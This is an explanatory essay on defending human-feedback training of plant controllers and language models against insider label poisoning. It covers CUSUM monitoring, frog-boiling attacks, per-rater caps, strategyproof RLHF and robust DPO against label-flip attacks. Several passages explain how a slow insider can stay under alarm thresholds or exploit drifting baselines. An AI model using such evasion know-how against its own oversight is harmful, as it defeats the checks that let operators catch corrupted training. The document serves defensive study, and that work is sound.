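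In one dataset in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for people who rated similar requests very differently. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

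Raters who were more consistent than the median judged requests more harshly, by about 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A company could do the same, believing it was only cleaning its data, and end up with a noticeably stricter chatbot.

The link between consistency and harshness may be partly an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. That would be another reason not to treat consistency as a measure of quality. The median rater gave clearly conflicting scores to 37% of the similar pairs they saw, and personal characteristics such as age or politics explained almost none of the differences between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether filtering raters in this way produces a better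 reward model.

Consistency checks also can't detect people who understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both may apply their own meaning consistently for years. Similarly, one operator may take "better" to mean cheaper and another to mean further from the alarm threshold. The plant should rewrite the question before it investigates either operator.

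*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts how two projects from 2022 chose labellers. OpenAI's researchers selected them partly by agreement. Anthropic's did not, though they banned a small number whose work was very poor. They let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, so they too influenced whose preferences the model learned.

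### The auditor can steer the system too

Suppose seven of a plant's twelve operators prefer to save steam and five prefer a wider safety margin. An auditor removes three of the seven for poor consistency scores, which leaves a majority of five to four for the wider margin. The auditor has reversed the majority without entering any labels, and all the remaining labels are honest.

Gold answers have a similar effect. If a supervisor decides that the economical setting is always right, operators who value the margin will fail the test. Those who want to keep their role may learn to answer as the supervisor would, especially since some systems train workers by telling them which gold questions they got wrong.

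A second experiment by Min and colleagues suggests how few trusted answers this could take. They simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs and a novice who labelled 8,218, and who weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently from the expert. They used influence scores based on the expert's labels to work out how the novice's priorities should change. After the adjustment, the novice agreed with the expert considerably more often. The researchers intended this as a way to train labellers, and it works as one if the expert is good, but a dishonest expert's bias would spread to thousands of labels that other people had entered in good faith.

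An auditor is therefore also an insider, often with more influence than any operator, so the plant has to limit what one auditor can do alone. Several people from outside the audited crew could answer each proposed gold question without seeing the crew's labels or one another's answers. The plant would keep the question only if nearly all of them agreed.

Labellers also need a way to appeal. *SemStyle* (2018), an image-captioning project, used a crowdsourcing service that required workers to answer at least 70% of known-answer questions correctly. The researchers revised or removed a few of these questions because workers kept making the same "mistake" on them, and some workers successfully challenged the official answer. If several experienced operators fail the same known-answer question, an error in the answer key is a more likely explanation than collusion.

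Allowing appeals makes it harder to keep gold questions secret, because a labeller can't contest one without learning which it was. The service that *SemStyle* used never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so revealing it afterwards did little harm as long as workers didn't share it with each other. This approach requires a constant supply of new questions, which is hard to maintain when each operator needs 420 of them.

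Someone other than the person who set the answers should decide whether to remove a labeller. Before the removal takes effect, engineers could train the reward model with and without the labeller's labels and list the decisions that change. If the only change is that the controller leaves a wider margin after a restart, plant staff, including the operator who gave the labels, can debate that margin directly and settle the disagreement about safety and cost as a matter of policy.

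## Audits that look for slow change over time

Gold questions and error tables work best against a labeller whose bias stays constant. To find an insider who starts honestly and adds a little more bias each month, an auditor has to compare current feedback, or the controller's current behaviour, with that of an earlier period. How well this works depends on which period the auditor chooses and how they combine data from different weeks.

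### Adding up small deviations

Suppose an operator judges 100 comparisons a week between an economical and a wasteful setting, and honestly prefers the economical one 70% of the time. The weekly share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The most familiar alarm, a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits, goes off when a single week's share is more than three standard deviations from 70%, here below about 56% or above about 84%.

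Suppose the operator starts reversing two or three labels a week, just enough to lower the average share to 67.7%, half a standard deviation below normal. The chance that any one week crosses a limit rises from 0.27% to only 0.644%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.00644, or about 155 weeks. The chart compares each week with the limits separately, so thirty slightly low weeks in a row count as no more evidence than one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of these methods, describes the effect of ignoring past observations as "information loss".

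A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. The auditor first turns each week's figure into z_t, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from normal in the direction that causes concern. The total is then

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds h. The allowance k comes off every week. In honest weeks z_t averages zero, so the total keeps sinking back. If the average shift is larger than k, the total climbs. It can't fall below zero, so years of honest labels don't build up a credit that an insider could spend later.

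*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, applies the rule to 15 simulated values with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first seven values vary around the normal level, and the true average is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth onwards.

| Value | z_t | S_t (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
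| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

None of the 15 values comes near three standard deviations. The largest, at 2.14, is one of the first seven, before anything had changed.

According to the same textbook, a CUSUM with these settings takes an average of 38 periods to detect a steady shift of half a standard deviation, while the three-sigma chart takes 155. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, averaging one every 465 periods instead of one every 370. These figures are for a pair of sums, one to detect rises and one to detect falls. The three-sigma chart is slightly quicker only for large jumps, and the textbook notes that people often run both for this reason.

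In thirty-eight weeks, the operator would still have entered about 87 false labels, and one working more slowly could enter more before the alarm. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a page from the statistics software maker JMP, gives an average wait of 139 periods for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. In this example, a shift of that size is little more than one false label a week, or about 160 before the alarm.

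Auditors can tune the chart to smaller shifts. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the best k as half the shift that the chart is meant to detect. By a standard approximation, lowering k to 0.25 and raising h to about 8.4 would cut the wait for the half-deviation shift from 38 weeks to about 30 without changing the false-alarm rate. The chart would, however, respond more slowly to large shifts.

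False alarms also become more frequent as the number of charts grows. One operator's chart gives a false alarm every nine years, but twelve operators' charts together give one about every 39 weeks. If the plant keeps a separate chart for each operator in each of five operating states, it will have 60 charts and a false alarm every eight weeks.

An insider who knows the settings can deliberately avoid setting off the alarm, since operators can easily count their own clicks. With only a three-sigma chart, the operator could hold the share at 57% indefinitely. With a CUSUM at k = 0.5, any long-run average below about 67.7% eventually sets off the alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) makes a similar comparison for attackers who tamper with a control system's sensors without causing an alarm. At false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, the upper bound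 on the damage was at least twice as large with a test of single readings as with a CUSUM.

### Baselines that follow the drift

All of this depends on a fixed definition of "normal." Many monitoring systems instead recalculate it from recent data so that seasonal changes and wear don't keep setting off alarms. An insider who manipulates feedback slowly can exploit this, because the recalculation can make the manipulated behavior part of what counts as normal.

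Suppose the operator's feedback drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a week, which is about one more false label per hundred every eleven weeks. The average of the previous 12 weeks is centered 6.5 weeks back, so it trails the current feedback by 6.5 × 0.02, or 0.13 standard deviations. This gap stays the same for as long as the drift continues at that rate, and it is well below the allowance k, so the CUSUM keeps falling back to zero.

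The gap from a frozen baseline grows to half a standard deviation after 25 weeks and a full standard deviation after 50, when the operator's 70% has fallen to 65.4%. Ignoring chance variation, the CUSUM with the usual settings would raise an alarm in week 47. The steam alarm in the earlier example missed a rise of 0.5% a month because it compared each month only with the one before. If it had compared each month with the first, the rise would have passed the 1% limit in the third month.

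Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much the choice of memory matters for one simple detector. The detector stores the average of past data points, accepts any new point within a fixed distance of that average, and updates the average to include it. If an attacker keeps adding points at the edge of the accepted range, the average gradually moves towards them.

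If the detector's memory is fixed at 100 points, each false point moves the average by a hundredth of a radius, so moving it five radii takes 500 points. If the detector keeps every point, each new one counts for less than the last, and moving the average five radii takes about 100 × (e⁵ − 1), or 14,700 points. The number of false points the attacker needs grows in proportion to the distance with fixed memory and exponentially when every point is kept.

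Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector that remembers everything also adapts very slowly to legitimate change. They found that limiting the attacker's share of the data gives better protection. Suppose 5% of the points come from the attacker, and the detector accepts all the honest points, whose centre stays fixed. The honest points pull the average back harder the further it moves, and their pull balances the attacker's at 0.05/0.95, or about a twentieth, of a radius. In a plant, honest colleagues provide that pull, as long as they give feedback on the same decisions as the insider.

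### A detector that learned from what it had missed

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an early experiment on gradual poisoning, in which the system under attack was a detector of unusual internet traffic. The detector learned which links in a large network usually had traffic that rose and fell together, and flagged traffic that did not fit the pattern. Every week it retrained on the previous week's data, after removing anything it had flagged.

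The simulated attacker wanted to flood one route later without setting off the detector, so it first sent junk traffic along that route, a little more each week, until large swings there looked normal. Before the poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the route by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

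The weekly clean-up did little to prevent this. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk. At 15% growth, it rejected much more at first, but the rate fell to the same low level after about a month. The filter was the previous week's detector, which had already learned from the junk it failed to remove. A plant that uses last month's reward model to flag suspicious labels this month would have the same problem.

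*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported that giving the detector a more detailed model didn't help. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) showed that gradual changes also defeated outlier filters in systems that estimate delays between computers.

Rubinstein and colleagues used artificial traffic for the multi-week experiment. Their six months of real data changed so much from week to week that the detector could not work consistently even without an attacker, so they generated stable traffic modelled on one real week. The detector failed even in this easy case. They note that on real, changing data, a learner can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning.

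Their remedy replaced variance with a measure of spread based on medians, because a few extreme values barely move a median. They report that poisoning had little effect on this version. A plant could similarly use the median operator as the crew's standard. If one of twelve operators falls from 70% to 40%, the crew's mean drops by 2.5 points while the median hardly changes, so that operator stands out. The method fails if most of the crew drifts together, and it is weak in a rare state that only two or three operators see.

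### Robots that fell before the alarm

Even an alarm that uses a frozen baseline may respond too late. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (March 2026), Hong tested this on four simulated walking and running robots. Hong altered the robots' observations rather than human feedback, and the controllers did not learn during the test. The experiment therefore concerns how quickly alarms respond to gradual error, not how feedback changes a controller.

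A second neural network predicted each robot's next observation. After a baseline of 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings and checked whether the prediction error set off any of several detectors. Within a narrow range of drift rates, the detectors went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it. That threshold varied about tenfold with the detector's settings, and Hong could not predict it for one robot from results on the others. A plant would probably have to measure its own threshold, for instance by adding known bias to a copy of its data.

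Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any alarm. At one drift rate it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector went off, since the detectors needed about 50 steps of altered data. Hopper is fragile and fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. The two sturdiest robots showed no such problem. A distillation column running close to a limit may be more like Hopper, which is another reason to keep interlocks that act without a statistical alarm.

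Hong also reports that none of the detectors detected an error that swung back and forth instead of growing, and attributes this to its positive and negative parts cancelling out. The swinging error's small size may also be part of the reason. At the same setting of 0.01, it never exceeded 0.01, while the growing error reached 7 by the end of a run.

Hong tried the CUSUM on the robots' prediction errors and got false alarms in more than 95% of the cases that had no drift, because those errors rise and fall naturally as a robot moves. The textbook's figures of 38 and 465 periods assume that honest values vary independently around a fixed level. Operators' feedback probably doesn't, since it depends on weather, product and workload. An auditor should first correct for those factors, then run the chart on past data from a trusted period to count the false alarms.

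### Replaying old cases and comparing sensors

An auditor can watch the controller as well as the feedback. A bias too small to find in any operator's labels may still show up in the controller's behavior, and some tests of that behavior have almost no random variation.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, ran a learning controller called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of a university and a building with shops and flats. It learned from measured energy use, without human labels, and retrained every day. Early versions of its model predicted energy use well but largely ignored the controller's actions, because those actions had rarely varied in the historical data.

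Average accuracy didn't reveal this, so the engineers wrote small tests. In one, they took a recorded situation with a chilled water target of 42°F and had the model predict how energy use would change if the target moved up or down by half a degree. They compared the prediction with what they expected from their knowledge of the equipment.

If a plant's controller learns from operators, engineers could store a few hundred recorded situations, including restarts, and run every new version of the controller on them. The inputs stay the same, so weather and wear can't explain a change in output. If the first version opens a steam valve to 40% in some case and the twentieth opens it to 43%, training has changed the controller, even if no two successive versions differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

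Training a neural network involves chance, so engineers would first need to retrain the controller several times on identical data to measure how much its responses vary by chance alone. A replay records only the controller's first response, not how the plant would have reacted. Stored cases also need the same secrecy as gold questions, because an insider who knew them could bias the controller only in other situations.

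Sensors need checking too, because an auditor may otherwise blame an operator for changes caused by a faulty instrument. When only one of the chillers in a BCOOLER plant was running, the water leaving it should have had the same temperature as the water in the common pipe downstream. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues plotted one temperature reading against the other and found that the two had drifted apart, until someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors and the readings jumped. Even perfect sensors could give slightly different readings, because they sit in different places.

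### Alternating the live controller with a frozen one

Replays show that a controller has changed but not what the change costs. Comparing this year's steam bill with last year's doesn't show the cost either, because the weather, workload and equipment have also changed. The BCOOLER trials dealt with this by alternating between two controllers.

For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both worked in similar weather and through the same weekly routine. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours into bands of similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant spent in each band. BCOOLER used about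 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

An invented example shows why the bands matter. Suppose a live controller has become slightly wasteful, but happened to run on cooler days than the frozen one:

| Controller | Cool hours | Hot hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 60 hours at 51 kW | 40 hours at 82 kW | 63.4 kW |
| Frozen | 40 hours at 50 kW | 60 hours at 80 kW | 68.0 kW |

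The overall averages make the live controller look 7% better. Within each band, it is 2% to 2.5% worse.

The rule-based controller that BCOOLER was compared against did not learn, so it effectively served as a frozen baseline. A plant could use an approved early version of its own learning controller in the same way. If the live version's advantage over the early version shrinks month after month, something in training has gone wrong, even if no operator's labels look odd.

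The method is slow to pick up small effects. Suppose adjusted daily steam use still varies by 5% from day to day, and each controller runs for 45 days. The difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.05 percentage points. With the error rates used for the gold questions, the trial would reliably detect waste of about 2.6%, but would often miss waste of 1%. The trial also costs money, since the plant gives up half the benefit of its better controller while it runs. A frozen version may become unsafe after a major change to the plant, so engineers would have to check it before running it.

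Alternation can reveal a difference without showing its cause. BCOOLER's savings grew during one trial, and Luo, Paduraru and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: it had more data, engineers fixed its software along the way, and autumn weather left more room for savings. They could not separate these effects. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that their evidence also comes from two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Nobody in those trials was trying to corrupt the controller.

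In a plant with human feedback, the frozen days would also help explain changes in approval rates. If an operator's approval rate falls from 90% to 80%, the controller may have become worse or the operator stricter. The frozen controller has not changed, so if the operator now approves only 80% of its decisions too, under similar conditions, the learning controller's training isn't the cause. This comparison works best if the screen doesn't show which controller is running.

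### Finding the cause of a change

An alarm from any of these checks means that something has changed, and most of the possible causes are innocent. In the BCOOLER plants, mineral scale, dirt and corrosion made the chillers less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restored them at once. Sensor readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. During the experiment, engineers made several changes to the software that carried out the controller's commands. Each of these could lead honest operators to change their feedback.

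The causes leave different traces in timing and in whose feedback changes:

| Cause | When the change appears | Whose feedback changes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear or fouling | Slowly, with a jump back after cleaning | Everyone who runs that equipment | Maintenance log |
| New equipment or software | On the day of installation | Everyone who runs it | Installation records, and a replay on the old software |
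| Sensor drift | Slowly, with a jump at recalibration | Everyone who relies on the reading | A second sensor |
| Season | With the weather, and it reverses | The whole crew | Earlier years at similar temperature and load |
| Revised instructions | On the date of issue | Everyone who received them | The dated text and who approved it |
| Near miss | After the incident | Mostly people on that shift | Incident log and the operator's account |
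| Deliberate bias | At any time, perhaps just after one of the events above | Often one person | Old cases judged again, by the operator and by outsiders |

Auditors usually date a change from a CUSUM by finding the last time the sum stood at zero, but this date can be wrong. In the textbook's example, the sum was last at zero after the first value, which dates the change to the second value, when it really came at the eighth. If the values were weekly, an auditor who relied on that date would search the maintenance log six weeks too early and might mistake an unrelated event for the cause. It is safer to treat the date as a range of a couple of months.

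The auditor next compares operators who faced the same conditions. If all twelve began to prefer a wider safety margin in March, the plant should look for something they share, such as a new instruction or a worn valve. If only one did, the auditor can mix recorded cases from last year into that operator's ordinary work. If the operator judges the old cases as before, the operator's standards probably haven't changed and the live situations have. If the operator now judges them differently, the plant's equipment can't be the reason, because the recordings are identical, but a new instruction or a near miss could be.

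The remaining evidence is the operator's own explanation. An operator who has sincerely become more cautious can usually say so, and their labels should match what they say. A saboteur has to either defend the wasteful preference to colleagues or deny a preference that the records show. Some would defend it well by pointing to a real near miss, so a security investigation should also look for evidence outside the labels, such as logins at odd hours or attempts to find out which cases the auditors use.

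Auditors should check revised instructions separately, because a supervisor could bias the controller by issuing one. Every operator would then follow it honestly, so comparing operators with one another would not reveal the bias. The auditor would need to find out who wrote the instruction, what reason they gave and whether anyone independent had approved it.

After an innocent change to the plant, engineers will want a new baseline because the old one no longer applies. But replacing the baseline too often can hide slow drift. An operator who drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a week moves only 0.26 in a quarter, so a baseline reset every quarter would never show much of the drift. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the original baseline and recording how much of the total change each reset accounts for. If new equipment explains a 2% rise in steam use and the total rise is 6%, the other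 4% still needs an explanation.

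## Measures that limit what one person's feedback can change

An audit can take most of a year to detect slow bias, and the controller keeps learning in the meantime. The cumulative chart in the earlier example took about 38 weeks to detect an operator who reversed two or three labels a week. Until an audit detects the bias, a plant can limit how far one person's feedback moves the controller and make sure it can undo the change. The plant can do this without first deciding whether anyone is dishonest, but these measures also burden honest operators.

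### Capping each person's weight

A cap on each person's share of the label weight works best if the plant applies it separately to each operating state. The night operator supplied 40 of the 100 restart labels, all against action A, which lowered the share of labels favoring A from 70% among honest labels to 42% overall. If nobody can hold more than 10% of the total weight for restarts, each of this operator's labels counts as a sixth of a label. A's weighted share then rises to 63%, and the controller still correctly prefers A. A 10% cap on the whole dataset would have had no effect, because the operator supplied only 2% of all labels.

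The cap does the most harm when the operator it limits is honest. The person who handles most of the restarts probably knows the most about them, and the plant would discount that person's feedback by five-sixths. If only three people handle restarts, one of them must hold at least a third of the weight, so a 10% cap is impossible. A cap also doesn't stop several operators who collude, or one person with several accounts.

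In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who lie to pull a system towards their own preferences. They proved that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

One remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each rater and take the median of each weight across those models. If eleven operators put a weight of about 1 on saving steam and a twelfth answers as if the weight were −10, the average falls to about 0.08, but the median stays at about 1.

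This protection needs a lot of data from each rater. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person judges, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Each person's comparisons must also cover the whole range of situations, and a dozen operators who have each seen eight restarts would fall far short. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a method with complete protection, which never rewards lying, can in the worst case achieve only a twelfth of the best possible result for a crew of twelve. Such a method has to obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, whatever the others want.

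According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), standard training gives raters no reason to lie in the special case where they can change which option they choose but not how consistently they choose it. Real operators can change both. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who picks the wasteful setting 99 times in 100 appears to prefer it more than five times as strongly as someone who picks it 70 times.

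### Who judges an item, and who checks it

Random assignment makes it harder for insiders to choose which decisions they judge. Academic conferences have tested it against reviewers who try to get a particular paper. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), a simulated reviewer bid the maximum for one paper and the minimum for all others. Under the usual assignment method, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never received it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it with these bids. A randomised method limited that reviewer's chance to 50%, the cap the researchers had set. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022) adds that the cap holds whatever else the reviewer can fake, although honest reviewers may waste time bidding for papers they won't get.

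A plant could do the same with recorded decisions. If software divided the 100 restarts at random among twelve operators, the night operator would judge about eight instead of 40, and A's rate would be about 64%. But day operators would then judge restarts they have rarely handled, from recordings that leave out some of the context. Software can't assign live takeovers at random, since only the operator on shift can take over. An administrator who controls the assignment software could still choose who judges which items.

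The plant could also use a second reviewer who doesn't see the first answer. Suppose the plant keeps a restart label only when an honest second reviewer agrees with it. It then keeps only 30% of the night operator's labels, and A's rate rises from 42% to 63%. However, the plant needs twice as many judgements and discards more than half of the labels. The rule also distorts honest data by discarding the cases where people disagree. With no insider, it turns a 70% preference into 84%.

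Few plants could check every label twice, so it makes sense to start with the labels that affect the controller most. The influence scores described earlier can identify these labels, and Min and colleagues' method computes the scores about 2.5 times faster than previous methods. But the second check gives the reviewer power over the labels that matter most. A reviewer who is the insider can defeat the check, and so can two people working together.

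### Training that tolerates flipped labels

A plant can change the training method instead of controlling who labels what. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tried to protect DPO from attacks like the one they had designed earlier. Their attacker can flip up to K labels anywhere in the dataset. The defender has only the altered dataset and an upper limit on K, with no trusted labels and no record of who gave which label.

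The Trim-K defence relies on an earlier finding that, in a simplified model, each flipped label shifts the training update by a fixed vector. The vector's length depends on how much the two options differ, not on which one won, so the defender can calculate it even from a flipped label. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the longest vectors before training, without trying to identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

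Among N labels, the flips that survive trimming can shift the average update by at most

K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the longest arrow left. With 10,000 labels and 500 flips, arrows of length 2 could shift the update by up to 0.10. If trimming leaves no arrow longer than 1, the limit falls to about 0.053. The full guarantee adds a term for the harm done by deleting honest labels. It covers every possible choice of K flips, even by an attacker who knows the defence, but it fails if the defender sets K too low. It also applies only to the simplified model, because in a neural network the arrows change during training.

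In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they call a severe stress test. The scores below measure how far each trained policy is from one trained by ordinary DPO on unaltered labels, so lower is better.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the longest arrows | Flips chosen to teach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
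| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Softer trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming plus a penalty for leaving the starting policy | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| The penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| An older correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels it deletes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flips, along with nearly 28,000 honest comparisons, and did worse than no defence. Most of the protection against that attack came from the penalty.

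The last row shows that the older correction was the best method against random errors but made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging, because it assumes that errors are random and a deliberate attacker's are not. A plant that adopts it mainly to correct careless labelling could therefore make a deliberate attack more harmful.

A single insider would probably flip far fewer than 30% of the labels. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% in smaller tests on three datasets, every method with the penalty produced a policy two to three times as far from the honest one as undefended DPO did, and plain trimming didn't help either.

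Unlike the night operator's attack, none of these attacks concentrates on one topic. Trimming ranks comparisons by arrow length, regardless of topic or rater. If the two options in a restart comparison usually differ a lot, trimming deletes most of the restart labels, both honest and false, and the controller learns little about restarts. If the options usually differ only slightly, trimming keeps most of the false labels.

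The guarantee is also weakest here. The night operator's bias changed only about 28 of 10,000 labels, so the limit on the average update is small. The limit on the change in the finished policy can still be large, because the theorem divides by a measure of how much information the data contain about the least-documented kind of decision. If only 1% of the comparisons concern restarts, that divisor is smaller than if all of them did, and the guarantee weaker, by a factor of roughly a hundred. A cap in each operating state handles this case better because it uses the rater's identity.

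*TPO* (2026), another method from October, can protect groups of data separately, which might suit rare states. Its tests on flipped labels did not use that protection.

### Signed records and closed accounts

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the record. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with five partners, recommends signing training data, explicitly including human feedback. Anyone who revises a record signs the new version. The record's history goes into an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data.

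At Walkerton, the foreman could write a new record sheet and destroy the original, but a ledger of this kind would have kept both. It would also expose an administrator who quietly reversed other people's labels. But the plant has to manage everyone's keys, and even a mis-click leaves a permanent entry. An operator who enters false labels signs them with a valid key, so the signature proves who gave a label but not that it was honest. Signing stops someone with a stolen password only if the key is kept on a separate device.

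Closing accounts as soon as people leave is cheaper and would have prevented the shutdown in Ellsworth County. It requires a separate login for every operator and will occasionally lock out a contractor who comes back. It does not stop current staff from manipulating the controller through their feedback, and it leaves former operators' labels in the training data.

### Delayed updates and rollback

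If a plant holds new labels for four weeks before training on them, staff have time to notice a burst of false labels from a stolen account and delete them before they have any effect. The NSA recommends a similar delay for public sources such as Wikipedia, where a freeze on edits before each snapshot lets reviewers remove malicious ones. However, the delay also makes the controller respond a month late to a worn valve. It does little to hinder a patient insider, because false labels that go unnoticed for 38 weeks still enter training after four.

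Dates can limit an attacker in another way. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) uses the time stamps on records to give guarantees that hold however many records the attacker falsifies. A plant could apply the idea by training a separate model on each month's labels and letting the latest twelve models vote. Someone who used a stolen account for two months could then influence only two votes, even with thousands of labels. An employee who falsified labels for seven months could influence a majority. Each model would also have only a month of data, which might include no restarts.

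Rollback puts an earlier version of the controller back into service. It takes little time if the plant has kept the old versions, but engineers have to decide how far back to go. A CUSUM's estimate of when the feedback changed can be wrong by weeks, so a cautious engineer would choose a version from well before that date and lose everything the controller had learned from honest feedback since that version.

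If the false labels remain in the dataset after the plant restores an earlier version of the controller, the next update will reintroduce the same bias. The plant therefore needs to retrain the restored version without the suspect's labels. This fails if the insider was already active when the oldest saved version was trained, or can delete saved versions.

### A release gate and the power to promote

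A release gate tests a controller before it runs equipment. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a hotel cooling controller that sets chilled-water valves and retrains every night on recorded commands and measured results. The controller doesn't learn from ratings, so the system is an example of a release gate but not of a feedback channel.

The controller starts in shadow mode, in which the software logs recommendations without carrying them out. It can become active after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or an operator can promote it. If the measured rate reaches 60%, the software demotes it automatically. A separate register must also list a unit as live before any command reaches its valve. Rules that training can't change limit how far each valve can move to 10 percentage points every five minutes, much as ENEOS kept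 rule-based limits around its controller.

The power to promote lets an operator skip the prediction test. An operator who also gave the controller feedback could bias it and then put the biased version into service. Automatic demotion would catch only crude sabotage. A rate of 59% wouldn't trigger it, and a controller that kept every room comfortable while wasting energy might record no violations.

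A plant with a feedback channel should therefore require someone who doesn't rate the controller to approve its updates, and log who approved them. This will delay some good updates, and it won't stop two people who collude. Any operator should still be able to demote the controller immediately, because that only restores the previous system. An insider could abuse this power to keep a good controller out of service, but everyone would see it happen.

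A slightly biased version might pass the gate without anyone's help. For example, the DPO version of the ordinary-user attack in *LLM Hypnosis* did not significantly change the model's score on a general knowledge test. The gate therefore needs tests aimed at rare states and at whatever an insider might want to waste.

Energy waste takes a long time to measure. Ali and colleagues use mainly the weather to estimate how much energy the old system would have used on the same days. They calculate that confirming a 10% saving with moderate confidence would take about four weeks, and confirming 5% about four months. Confirming waste of the same size would presumably take as long. At the hotel where the controller is now in shadow mode, a meter is awaiting repair, so they can't yet judge energy use there.

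The gate also needs a fixed reference. Each night's training pulls the new version towards the actions of the controller already in use. If every promoted version became the next night's reference, small changes could add up. The trial instead compares new versions with one fixed controller, and the target is to keep the median difference in valve position within five percentage points over four weeks. The trial has covered 104 units since September but has never moved a valve, so the automatic demotion has not yet been tested on a real failure.

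### What official guidance says about operators

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice from nine agencies in seven countries on using AI to run physical equipment. It tells owners to control who can view or change training data, and to protect the data from "access abuse" and from deliberate or accidental poisoning. It also recommends analysing users' behaviour, logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and keeping a known good state to restore. As failsafes, it recommends a way to bypass the AI and thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control.

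All of this would help against an insider, but the guidance treats the human in the loop as a safeguard. It lists three benefits of human involvement (safety, reliability and trust) and no risks of manipulation. It describes operators as a weakness only when false alarms overload them, they lose manual skills or they misread the AI's output. "Access abuse" could cover a dishonest operator, but CISA doesn't connect it with ratings or corrections.

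The guidance suggests adding points where humans can intervene when AI is updating control logic. This is reasonable for a controller that doesn't learn from its operators, but it could backfire for one that does. If the plant saves those interventions as corrections for the controller to learn from, each new intervention point also gives an insider another way to bias it. The plant can avoid this by letting operators intervene at any time while deciding separately which interventions to use for training.

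The earlier NSA guidance is more relevant to this threat. It advises organisations to secure data against insiders from the moment they collect it, and to revalidate the model whenever they add user feedback. But it addresses unauthorised changes, and an operator who enters a false label is authorised to enter labels.

It also advises that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is probably true on average, since most gradual change in a plant is innocent, but an insider who works slowly would escape investigation under this rule. The recommended response to drift is to retrain regularly on the latest data, which would teach the controller the insider's bias.
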